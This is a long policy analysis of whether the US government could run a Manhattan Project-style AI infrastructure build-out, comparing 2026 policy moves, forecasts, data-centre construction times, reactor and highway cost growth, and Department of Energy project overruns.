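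He was also right that the government would step in. Early in 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Fortune, quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, described this as potentially "a sort of soft nationalization". On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two newest models to any foreigner. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch both off for everyone, and public access to one of them returned only after 18 days. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, says an administration that firmly opposed AI regulation issued the order after a 24-hour scramble over a reported security flaw.

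The June order is good evidence that the US government can change policy overnight, but weak evidence that it could build AI infrastructure. To shut a model down, an official only has to send a letter, and the company carries out the order. A building programme needs officials to keep making competent decisions for years, and Rasser thinks the government lacks a trusted process even for judging whether a model is a security risk.

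Since then, much of the alarm has pushed policy towards restraint. In September Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Company leaders signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump on 29 September, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) describes Congress and the president as still "far from consensus" on the government's role. This is a problem for the argument from emergency, because officials who fear the AI systems themselves may well decide to build less. Roosevelt's advisers feared a German bomb, and the obvious response was to build one first.

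In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists three vice chairs, who come from the Defense Department, the federal personnel office and the Federal Trade Commission. All four leaders have law degrees, and none comes from the Department of Energy. Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

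So far, the US effort looks more like the Uranium Committee of 1939 than the Manhattan Engineer District. The leading AI companies have not merged, and Congress has not appropriated trillions of dollars for chips and power. Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that the Uranium Committee also looked unpromising, and the Manhattan Project still followed.

### What the emergency of 1942 supplied

The war gave the Manhattan Project money, secrecy and a public willing to make sacrifices. The United States has no declared war now. Congress's spending during Covid suggests that it might find the money without one, but it is harder to imagine the Army clearing land for another Oak Ridge in peacetime without explaining why.

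The United States again has a rival to fear, at least in part. American scientists did not know how far behind Germany was, and their fear was enough to motivate the bomb project. China is a far more serious competitor in AI than Germany was in nuclear weapons. Harris and Harris point to a Chinese investment plan of a trillion yuan, worth about $275 billion after adjusting for local prices, and Pham says the lead of American models has shrunk from years to months. But the American government has not agreed that a national project is the answer, as it had for the bomb by the end of 1942.

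The biggest difference is in industry. In 1940 about one American worker in seven was unemployed, and the Depression had left many factories with spare capacity. Most of that slack was gone when work began on K-25 in 1943, so it helped the wider mobilisation more than it helped Groves. He benefited more from manufacturers that could switch products, such as Chrysler, a carmaker that made the diffusers for K-25. By Pham's figures, American industry built more than 190,000 aircraft in under four years.

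AI suppliers have little spare capacity because private companies are already buying what they make, and a car factory cannot switch to making advanced chips. Most of those chips come from Taiwan, and Chinese factories supply key data centre components. Harris and Harris say that moving these supply chains to the United States would take years. A priority rating could require American suppliers to serve a federal project first, but it would not speed up their production, and it would not directly bind a factory in Taiwan.

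Existing data centres, however, are easier to convert than wartime factories were. The chips that answer customers' questions can also train a model for the government, and engineers mainly need to load different software. If the president pushed commercial users aside and the courts allowed it, the government could probably gather several gigawatts of computing power within months. The claim that physical constraints are choices about priority is therefore mostly right for existing compute but much weaker for adding more. Even so, *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, by Berg and Ho, estimates that a national project could bring forward the growth in compute by about two years.

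Harris and Harris think Congress would probably pay for a full national project only after AI had shown abilities that obviously resembled a weapon of mass destruction, by which time it would be too late to start one with reasonable security. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, researchers at RAND, a policy institute, want the government to spend money now to keep its options open, partly by drawing up "break-glass plans" for a crisis. Such plans could speed up the decision, but somebody would still have to order the transformers and chips years ahead.

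## The view that AI does not need or suit a state-directed project

Some people see no need for a contingency plan because they don't think the government should build AI infrastructure at all. Some of them argue that companies already build on the necessary scale, so the state should supply only land, permits and security. Others argue that the atomic bomb is a bad model for AI, whoever does the building, and some hold both views.

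People often combine opposition to the Manhattan Project as a model with opposition to any large state programme, but it is possible to hold either view alone. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025), an essay for the legal site Lawfare, rejects the Manhattan Project as a model but still calls for a very large federal programme, patterned on Apollo. Both writers have worked in government, Chessen as a diplomat and Martell as the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer.

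### Leaving it to the companies

The Trump administration began close to the first position. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation would paralyse a promising technology, and the administration's AI Action Plan that July gave private companies the central role. Officials still liked the wartime comparison. *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (Burnham and Fixler, 2025) notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright drew explicit parallels between the bomb project and AI.

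The case for private leadership is that large AI companies have readier access than any federal agency to the money, chips, engineers and customers needed to build a campus. Builders also need permits and protection from foreign spies, which are the government's responsibility. If an agency built its own campuses, it would use the same suppliers and contractors, so much of the capacity it added would be offset by reductions in other projects.

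Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, call the idea of a new Manhattan Project "unrealistic and reductive" because the AI industry has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. They expect the government to take control of advanced AI gradually, as its security worries grow.

Events in 2026 fit that prediction better than they fit a policy of staying out. On 5 June President Trump said the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) treats this as endorsing an argument that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had made days earlier. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea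 of giving US sovereign funds a 5% stake in the leading AI companies.

A 5% stake would give the public a share of the profits but little say over what anyone built, so it would not make the build-out state-directed in any useful sense. A stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would also bring little infrastructure, since both often use other companies' machines.

### What the forecasters predicted

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (2025), a report by Anderson-Samways and Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes a forecasting exercise. The exercise did not find that a second Manhattan Project was infeasible, although the Washington Examiner column that proposed copying the federal vaccine programme said the exercise had "confirmed" this.

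Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy took part. The organisers asked them to suppose that someone in the United States had, by the end of 2035, built an AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. What was the chance that a government-led project had built the first one? The average answer was 34%, with a 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. The participants divided the 34% among five routes:

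- a government-led consortium of laboratories: 14%
- a single private contractor: 9%
- a government laboratory: 4%
- a company nationalised partway through: 4%
- a company compelled by law: 3%

They gave the government about a one-in-three chance of leading, and a much lower chance of doing the work itself. Four of them pointed out that government laboratories are far behind the industry in compute and especially in talent. Four expected the government to prefer a supporting role, and four thought the system might arrive before a slow-moving government had organised anything.

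The participants also saw data on 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects (those costing more than 0.1% of GDP) but only 23% of the important AI developments. Much of the disagreement about private leadership is about whether an AI build-out is mainly a very expensive construction job, where the record favours the state, or mainly AI research, where it favours companies.

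The exercise is limited evidence about infrastructure. The participants estimated what would happen rather than what could happen. A project also counted as government-led if the government decided when to start and stop developing the model and then acquired it, so such a project could run entirely on rented machines.

### What companies may not provide

Companies build what they expect to sell. Chessen and Martell complain that private money is heavily biased towards generative AI, which produces text and images, and want public money for other technical approaches in case China finds a better one. That is a reasonable argument for research grants, which cost little compared with a gigawatt campus. Companies also have little reason to keep spare computing capacity for a national emergency, just as no power company would build a plant to stand idle without a contract that paid for it. But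 a government could pay companies to keep that capacity available without running the facilities itself.

Private builders also depend on investors' confidence. If lenders lost it, construction would stop on the private campuses a government relied on, even if the country still needed them. But a slump would also leave half-built sites and idle contractors, and that might be the cheapest time for the state to step in. The risk is therefore a better argument for having money and plans ready than for starting a federal programme during the boom.

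Security is a more serious problem. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) wrote that, as of September 2024, no AI company had reached level three on RAND's five-level security scale, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Stopping a determined foreign state takes level four or five. Those levels would require intrusive vetting, limits on travel, and work in windowless rooms without personal phones. Belfield expects such rules to hurt recruitment and slow research, so he doubts that any company would adopt them unless its competitors had to as well. Some would also be illegal for a company to adopt on its own, because American employers cannot discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it.

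This is a strong objection to leaving companies to themselves, but it does not show that the state has to own the campus. The federal government already requires defence contractors to protect secrets in their own buildings, and it could require the same of AI companies.

### How AI differs from the bomb

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The differences between AI and nuclear technology that scholars raise most often are that AI has many uses, companies lead its development, it is software, it changes very fast, and people disagree about its dangers. Most of these works are about treaties and regulation, and the differences seem to have other implications for who should build data centres.

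The Manhattan Project had one customer and one product, so Groves could settle an argument by asking which choice would produce a bomb sooner. AI is useful across the economy, and Chessen and Martell argue that the country that applies it most widely will gain more than the country that merely invents it. Their Apollo-style programme therefore covers schools, health care, data collection and power plants as well as research. This breadth is a weakness, because the programme would lack the single clear test of success that Apollo had. A government that only wanted compute could set a target almost as clear as a bomb, such as ten gigawatts by a fixed date, but it would still have to decide who got to use the machines.

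Nobody in 1942 was going to make plutonium for profit, so the government had to pay for the plants. AI companies have paying customers, so public money might only replace private money. This is probably the most important difference for feasibility, and it would both hinder and help a federal project. The government would have to outbid or displace other buyers, but if it changed its mind, it could sell a data center campus, though the chips would lose value quickly. The builders of the K-25 uranium enrichment plant could count on a buyer only for its power station.

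The wartime government brought the leading physicists into a project it controlled. Today, according to the Washington Examiner, nearly all the leading AI research teams trace their origins to two companies, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The contrast is weaker for construction, because in 1942 the Army hired DuPont and Chrysler for industrial skills it lacked. Burnham and Fixler add that the bomb grew out of decades of open science and a welcome for foreign talent, not just three years of frantic work. They are right, but a data centre programme can buy existing hardware.

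The comparison between AI and the bomb holds up quite well on infrastructure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's 2023 argument that nuclear weapons need a great deal of infrastructure, whereas AI is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. This is misleading for the largest models, which need gigawatt campuses. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) likens compute to uranium and data centres to enrichment plants, partly because both need heavy capital investment. Belfield finds the AI supply chain even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many of its steps depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods on the international nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

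**Secrecy.** Belfield recounts how officials put much of the Manhattan Project's money into an account hidden from Congress and the vice president. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, still obtained the project's secrets. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that an AI project's key ideas would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos. Chessen and Martell think secrecy would also reduce public trust. They point to nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but still lost public support, partly because of its association with weapons. The federal government would need the public's trust whenever it asked a county to accept a data center campus.

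Hatz thinks critics make too much of such differences. She argues that finding out a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a useful lesson. By the same reasoning, someone planning data centres could study how Groves bought land and placed orders without wanting to copy his secrecy.

### Whether rivals would let it finish

A project can also fail because somebody attacks it, as AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They picture the government using the Defense Production Act to send chips to a desert compound, where top researchers try to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In their view, satellites would easily spot the compound, many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals because so much of the AI talent is Chinese, and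 China would not wait for the United States to gain permanent dominance.

"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that a rival would begin with spying and move on to covert sabotage, such as using well-placed or extorted insiders to tamper with a model or its training data. The rival might then launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems and nearby power plants and, as a last resort, fire missiles. Burying the data centres would not solve the problem. Construction would take three to five times as long and the cost would rise into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The delay would give saboteurs more time to interfere and defeat the purpose of a crash project, which is to build quickly.

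*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It argues that rivals able to spy on the project could steal its results and keep pace, while rivals unable to do so would have a reason to attack before it finished. Hiding the whole effort would be very hard, because a rival could watch energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. The paper also cites a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. This result is suggestive, but it is mostly evidence of what the players believed.

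The argument is strong against the desert compound but much weaker against a public network of data centres. Both works are about an open bid for superintelligence, which a rival could see as a threat to its survival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to spare data centres that only serve consumers. Private campuses are just as visible from space, so the danger comes more from the project's declared aim and its concentration in one place than from public ownership. Several sites would be harder to disable, but also less efficient and harder to guard.

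Dispersal inside the United States would not reduce the danger of a war over Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. A project that provoked such a war could lose its main source of advanced chips.

### Sharing the project with allies

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies. He models it on the F-35 fighter program, in which Lockheed Martin leads contractors from several countries. Allied governments joined in tiers, and those that paid more got more of the technology and earlier access. In the AI version, the main sites would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. The US government would broker the deal, secure land, permits and energy, and make the final decisions. Companies would already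 have ordered the current generation of chips, so the partnership would commit to buying the next generation and build a single pilot cluster before expanding.

The plan addresses a weakness of a purely American project. A priority rating from Washington does not bind a factory in Taiwan, but the Taiwanese government might help if it had a share in the project. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea also have companies that are essential to the chip supply chain. Belfield thinks including allies would also make the project less frightening to China, because an American president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack while consulting half a dozen other governments.

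Consultation would also slow the project, and every new member would be another possible source of leaks, as Fuchs, a British citizen, was for the Manhattan Project. Belfield admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overruns. He considers a fully state-run project very unlikely because of its cost, the lawsuits and the government's lack of capacity and practice, yet he ranks his own proposal as even less feasible. He ranks private projects as the most feasible because several already exist.

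## Whether American construction has become slower and more expensive

Private AI campuses are the best evidence that Americans can still build large things quickly. Most other measures of American construction suggest the opposite, and pessimists rely on them. Since the early 1970s, output per construction worker has fallen and the costs of building a mile of highway and a nuclear reactor have risen, though by very different amounts.

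### Output per worker

Labour productivity is the value of an industry's output, adjusted for inflation with a price index, divided by the number of people who work in the industry. On this measure the average American worker produced more than three times as much in 2023 as in 1948, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The average construction worker produced about the same in both years. Construction productivity has been falling since the 1970s, and by 2020 it was more than 30% below its 1970 level.

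One possible explanation is that the price index is wrong. A new house has better wiring and insulation than a house from 1970, and if the index treats the cost of those improvements as inflation, real output will look too low. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2023) avoids this problem by measuring housing output in physical terms. Physical output per worker also fell or, at best, stayed flat over several decades. The paper concludes that bad measurement is probably not the full explanation, although a physical count can miss improvements in quality.

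Goolsbee and Syverson also found that construction firms have become less efficient at turning materials into finished work. The states with the most productive builders have not gained a larger share of national construction, and may have lost some. In most industries, better producers take business from worse ones and raise the average, but this does not seem to happen much in construction.

In 2018, economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics found a more positive trend using separate price indexes for several kinds of construction. Productivity had grown in homebuilding and had grown fastest in industrial construction, the kind closest to a data centre. Their figures start in 1987 or later, so they don't rule out a steep fall in the 1970s. But given these figures, the industry-wide average looks like a poor guide to any one type of building.

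In *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (2024), Leonardo D'Amico, Edward Glaeser and colleagues show that the number of homes built per worker rose sharply after the Second World War and fell sharply after 1970, as local land-use rules became stricter. They argue that the rules caused the decline by keeping projects small, which kept building firms too small to have much reason to invest in better methods. If they are right, a federal programme on a few very large sites would avoid much of the problem.

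The productivity decline is also too small to rule out a crash programme. If output per worker falls by 30%, a job that once needed 100 workers needs about 143. The extra labour would be expensive, and a serious problem if electricians were scarce, but a determined government could pay for it. The highway and reactor figures are much worse.

### The cost of a mile of highway

The Interstate highway system is useful for measuring costs because the states built roughly the same product for nearly forty years. Brooks and Liscow (2023), in *Infrastructure Costs*, collected the states' spending on new Interstate miles and matched it to the places where each stretch opened. A new mile cost about $8.75 million between 1956 and 1969, in 2016 dollars. By the 1980s it cost roughly $25 million, according to the companion study by Brooks and Liscow, in *Can America Reduce Highway Spending?*

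The increase remains after Brooks and Liscow adjust for the geography they could observe, so it probably didn't arise just because the states built the easy stretches first and left the mountains and cities until last. Real wages and material prices hardly changed, so they explain little of the increase.

Two overlapping explanations remain. One is that Americans got richer and their homes became more valuable. Richer residents may want sound walls, or a longer route that avoids their neighbourhood, and can afford them. Rising incomes and house prices account for about half of the increase in the published version of the research, although Brookings, summarising an earlier version, reported that they accounted for nearly all of it.

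The other explanation is what Brooks and Liscow call "citizen voice", the growing ability of residents to influence government decisions through hearings, reviews and lawsuits. Costs began to climb in the early 1970s, just as residents gained these powers. This fits Dunkelman's account of how vetoes multiplied, but the evidence is only suggestive because much else changed in America around 1970. The data also stop in 1993, so they do not show whether highways have become even harder to build since then.

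By Dunkelman's reasoning, the highway record is a warning about transmission lines more than about buildings on a single plot.

### Why reactors cost more

Nuclear plants are each built on a single site, and their costs rose even faster. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, a 2020 paper by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT, attributes more than half of the increase in American reactor costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that increase.

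They also found that later plants of a given design tended to cost more than the first one. Manufacturers expect the opposite, because workers normally get better with practice. In recent plants, labour productivity was as low as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

Reactors have not become more expensive everywhere. A 2016 study by Jessica Lovering and colleagues compared reactor costs in seven countries and found that they had fallen in South Korea, which kept building similar reactors at a steady pace. Other researchers objected that the comparison left out interest, which can be a large part of the cost when a project runs late. Still, South Korea's experience suggests that America's cost increases had a lot to do with how Americans built reactors.

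The two newest reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia are the most expensive recent example. State regulators approved Units 3 and 4 in 2009. The owners, led by the utility Georgia Power, expected the reactors to cost about $14 billion and to be running in April 2016 and April 2017. Unit 3 entered service on 31 July 2023 and Unit 4 on 29 April 2024. Each was about seven years late, and the total cost was roughly $35 billion, including interest.

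Several things went wrong:

- Nobody had yet completed a reactor of this model, Westinghouse's AP1000, and work began before Westinghouse had finished the detailed design.
- The plan was to make large sections in a factory and lift them into place. Many arrived late, or with defects and missing paperwork, and had to wait for repairs.
- American companies had built hardly any reactors for decades, so suppliers and workers were learning on the job.
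- Westinghouse had accepted much of the risk of overruns, and they helped to bankrupt it in March 2017. The owners had to take over the project and hire Bechtel to finish construction.
- Federal inspectors found in 2021 that crews had installed some safety cables incorrectly, which meant more rework.

Each delay also added interest on the owners' existing debt. In South Carolina, the owners of two reactors of the same model abandoned construction in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

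An untried design seems to explain much of the delay at Vogtle, which is often used as proof of American decline. China's first AP1000, at Sanmen, was also years late. It took a little over nine years from the first concrete for the reactor to commercial operation, and Vogtle 3 took only about a year longer. Vogtle's owners also said that work went more efficiently on Unit 4, which was a copy of Unit 3. However, China spent far less money on Sanmen than the owners spent on Vogtle.

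Groves's decision to start building K-25 before the design was ready would be risky to copy. It worked partly because nobody objected to the overrun. Vogtle's builders also started before their design was ready, and this bankrupted the main contractor.

### How long the AI campuses took

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, claims the fastest construction times. In September 2024 Musk announced that xAI had built Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, in 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives a slightly longer time of 131 days, from the first construction work on 24 April until the full cluster was running.

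But xAI had refitted a former Electrolux factory rather than building a campus from nothing, and the cluster needed only about 139 megawatts. xAI also had to redo some of the work, later replacing all the air-cooled chillers with cooling towers. During the changeover, the site's estimated capacity dropped from 340 to 268 megawatts for part of autumn 2025.

SpaceX claims an even shorter time, 91 days, for the first cluster at Colossus 2, its second Memphis site. *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue* quotes this figure from the company's share filing, along with an industry norm of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that nearly eight months passed between land clearing in February 2025 and the first working cluster that October, so SpaceX must have started its count well after the work began.

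Sources also disagree about how long Amazon took to open seven buildings at its New Carlisle campus. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) reports that construction began in September 2024 and that the buildings were running seven months later. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reports that land clearing began in February 2024 and the buildings opened in June 2025, sixteen months later. Both timelines are fast, but the second is more than twice as long.

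Epoch AI's dates are more useful because it applies the same rules to every site. It counts a project as started when satellite images or permits show land clearing or construction. It normally assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished, and allows more time if the power or cooling equipment is missing. It estimates power largely from the size of the cooling equipment. These estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, although they were almost exact at the two sites where Epoch AI could check them.

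In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast when five American sites would each reach a gigawatt of total power, including overheads. The table compares those forecasts with what happened. The arrival dates are based on Epoch AI's later estimates of power for computing, multiplied by its usual allowance for overheads, which is 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and 1.4 for most others. The last column gives Epoch AI's late November 2026 figures for computing alone.

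| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Reached 1 GW | Latest computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | January 2026 | March 2026 | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceX) | February 2026 | By mid-June 2026 | 1,246 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026 (borderline) | Not yet | 636 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | Not yet | 676 MW |
| Abilene, Texas (Stargate) | July 2026 | About November 2026 | 824 MW |

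All five missed their dates. New Carlisle was about two months late, Colossus 2 and Abilene were up to four months late, and Prometheus is already at least six months behind. Part of the gap at Prometheus comes from a data correction. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 Epoch stopped counting six buildings it had mistaken for part of the AI site. Microsoft's larger campus in Wisconsin has slipped too. The November 2025 forecast had it fully running by September 2027, but Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts completion in the second quarter of 2028.

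Crews began clearing land at Abilene at the end of May 2024, and the first building was running by late September 2025. The site's latest figure, 824 megawatts, is also uncertain because part of it is inferred. Oracle told investors on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts between them. Epoch AI inferred the rest in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* because the eighth building looked in March much as the third had looked seven months before it opened. Epoch AI had originally expected the last two buildings in July.

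These delays are small compared with Vogtle's. Abilene took about 29 months to reach a gigawatt, against a forecast of 26, while Vogtle took about twice as long as its owners had planned. The comparison favors Abilene somewhat, since its forecast dates from when the site was half built and Vogtle's from before construction started. But even without considering the forecasts, three campuses reached a gigawatt within about two and a half years of the first land clearing.

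Failed projects are mostly missing from this record. Epoch AI includes a planned data centre only when construction has started and the project has a good chance of being finished. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by SynMax, a company that sells satellite monitoring, covers 138 projects and finds that build times have fallen by five months, but this finding applies only to projects that break ground. If a developer spends three years failing to get a grid connection, neither set of figures reflects that delay.

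The campuses are also much weaker evidence about cost than about speed. Epoch AI's estimates come to about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power at all three of Abilene, New Carlisle and Colossus 2. Sites with different owners, chips and cooling systems are unlikely to have cost the same per gigawatt, so Epoch probably applied a standard rate rather than using the builders' accounts. Some of these projects may have gone well over budget without outsiders knowing.

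### Why the campuses went up faster

One reason is that crews could repeat the same work across Abilene's eight buildings of about 103 megawatts each. Reactor builders have often hoped for the same benefit and failed to get it, so repetition alone cannot be enough.

Data centres also tolerate mistakes much better than reactors do. If a rack fails, a technician can replace it while the others keep working. A reactor's owner has to satisfy federal inspectors on hundreds of points before loading any fuel, and one badly installed cable can hold up the whole plant. Abilene's first building was in use for months while the last ones were unfinished, whereas a reactor produces no power until almost all of the plant is finished.

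Data centre developers also have a wide choice of land. Epoch AI notes that distance from users matters little, so companies can build in parts of the Midwest and South with plentiful gas and less red tape. They usually need only one large plot, so they disturb few neighbours. But states that welcome data centres can later restrict them. Texas stopped approving data centre permits in August 2026 and has since resumed. *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* (Haslam, 2026) reports that builders are rushing to get approval before a new governor arrives in January.

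Companies also pay for speed because delay is expensive. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, a gigawatt campus holds about $28 billion of computing equipment. If that equipment loses its value evenly over five years, it loses more than $450 million in value each month it sits idle. Overtime and expensive generators cost far less. Vogtle's owners also lost money from delay, but regulators let Georgia Power pass most of its share of the cost to customers.

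The fastest builders also avoided waiting for the grid. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* explains that xAI reused existing industrial buildings and that only one of its three data centres in the area draws firm power from the grid. The other two run on a 1.2 GW gas plant that xAI built across the state line in Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests the company may have chosen Mississippi to get the turbines approved sooner.

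Meta tried to save time at its Prometheus data centre site by putting computers in tents. The first five permanent buildings there took two to three years each, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, while crews put up five tent structures within months. But Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes twelve tents on the northern part of the site that looked complete by the end of August 2026 and had no working power plant. Six of them may have to wait about two years, until the third quarter of 2028, when the gas plant meant for them should be ready.

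A government could copy much of this by ordering one standard building many times, using land it already owns, and putting power plants on the site. It would find it harder to act like a customer who loses $450 million a month, because officials usually risk more by overpaying a contractor than by finishing a federal project late, a problem Groves could ignore during the war.

### What would go quickly and what would not

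The buildings, cooling systems and racks of a federal AI project would probably go up much as Abilene did. A competent agency with money, chips and a site that already had power could reasonably expect a gigawatt in about two years. Even if the buildings and power equipment cost twice as much as planned, the total would rise by only about a third, because most of the budget goes on computing equipment.

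On-site gas plants fall in the middle. Engineers know how to build them and xAI did it quickly, but finished tents in Ohio are still waiting for their gas plants, and new turbine orders face a long queue. Chip factories also take longer to build than data centres. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC started building its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production in late 2024.

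New reactors would carry most of the risks that Vogtle did, especially if the government chose an untried design. At Vogtle's final cost of about $16 billion per gigawatt, reactors would add almost 40% to the price of a campus, which a rich government could afford. The delay would be harder to accept, because reactors approved today would start running in about 2040 if they took as long as Vogtle's.

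Transmission lines are the part of the project most like the Interstates. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* says a new line usually takes about a decade, roughly four times as long as Abilene took to reach a gigawatt. A government that wanted ten gigawatts by 2030 could not rely on new long-distance lines unless it could get them approved much faster. Otherwise, it would have to find places with spare power or build its own plants, and start on the power before the data centres, as the builders of K-25 did in 1943.

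## How federal agencies have managed large projects since the Cold War

Private companies built the fastest AI campuses. If the federal government ordered its own, the work would probably go to the Department of Energy (DOE), which inherited the Manhattan Project's sites and laboratories. Harris and Harris also chose DOE to lead a national AI project. DOE has a poor record with large construction projects. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, put the department's contract management on its list of high-risk programmes in 1990. GAO has since taken DOE's smaller projects off the list, but the biggest ones remain on it.

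### Three nuclear plants

Three plants on DOE's weapons sites account for much of this reputation.

| Plant | First cost estimate | Latest cost estimate | First date for operation | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOX fuel plant, Savannah River | About $1bn (2002) | $17.2bn (2016) | 2007 | 2048; cancelled in 2018 |
| Uranium Processing Facility, Oak Ridge | $1.1bn (2004) | $10.35bn (2024) | 2026 (set in 2018) | 2034 |
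| Waste treatment plant, Hanford | $4.3bn (2000) | $18.5bn (2025) | 2011 | 2027, for part of the plant |

The figures are not adjusted for inflation, but consumer prices have only about doubled since 2000, so inflation explains a modest part of the growth.

DOE wanted the MOX (mixed-oxide) plant in South Carolina to turn surplus weapons plutonium into fuel for power reactors. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), DOE's nuclear weapons agency, ran the project. Construction did not begin until 2007, when the estimated cost had already reached $4.8 billion. DOE approved that estimate before the design was complete, and GAO reported that critical components then cost an average of 60% more than expected.

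The government also had very few people watching the contractor. NNSA officials estimated that four or five staff oversaw the project from 2005 to 2007, according to GAO's *Project Management* (2018). The staff of the next few years knew how to run programmes but had little experience of building complicated nuclear plants, and they missed several warnings:

- Crews worked more slowly than planned, but the contractor kept using the old productivity rates in its forecasts.
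- The contractor got credit for progress when it bought materials. NNSA officials said it therefore bought pipes and electrical panels too early, and later design changes made some of them useless.
- The contractor covered overruns from its reserve fund, which hid them.
- The estimated chance of finishing within budget fell from 85% in 2009 to 45% in 2011.

The contractor disputes much of this, saying that buying in bulk saved money and that NNSA staff helped write the rules for measuring progress. Either way, NNSA did not ask for a realistic estimate until January 2012. DOE proposed cancelling the plant in February 2016, but Congress kept paying for it. Congress later allowed cancellation only if the energy secretary certified that another method would cost less than about half as much. NNSA stopped work in October 2018, after spending nearly $6 billion.

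The Uranium Processing Facility is still under construction at Y-12, where the Manhattan Project built its electromagnetic plant. It will replace Building 9212, which dates from 1945. In 2012 NNSA found that the equipment would not fit in the new building, because the contractor had mismanaged its subcontractors' designs. Raising the roof added an estimated $540 million. After NNSA set a firm budget of $6.5 billion in 2018, the cost rose by almost $4 billion. About $770 million of the increase came from subcontractors, who had to keep changing the order of their work because equipment arrived late, according to GAO's *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025). Direct Covid measures, such as extra buses for workers, cost only $34 million.

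Some of the mistakes at MOX happened again at Y-12. The contractor had spent 90% of its $412 million reserve by April 2021, more than four years before the planned finish. As at MOX, spending the reserve made the overruns look smaller. GAO has complained for years that such problems recur after NNSA declares them solved.

In December 2000, DOE hired Bechtel to build a plant at Hanford that would turn radioactive waste into glass. GAO's *Hanford Waste Treatment Plant* (2012) puts the original cost at $4.3 billion and the original completion date at 2011. In 2004, GAO urged DOE to stop designing such plants while building them. By mid-2022, DOE had spent $13 billion and treated no waste, according to The Columbian's *Cost to clean up Hanford radioactive waste is skyrocketing*. Workers have since begun making glass from the less radioactive waste, according to Nuclear News' *DOE nuclear cleanup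 costs, schedule delays continue to rise, GAO says* (2026). But the latest estimate, $18.5 billion, excludes construction of the building for the most radioactive waste, which could add up to $14 billion.

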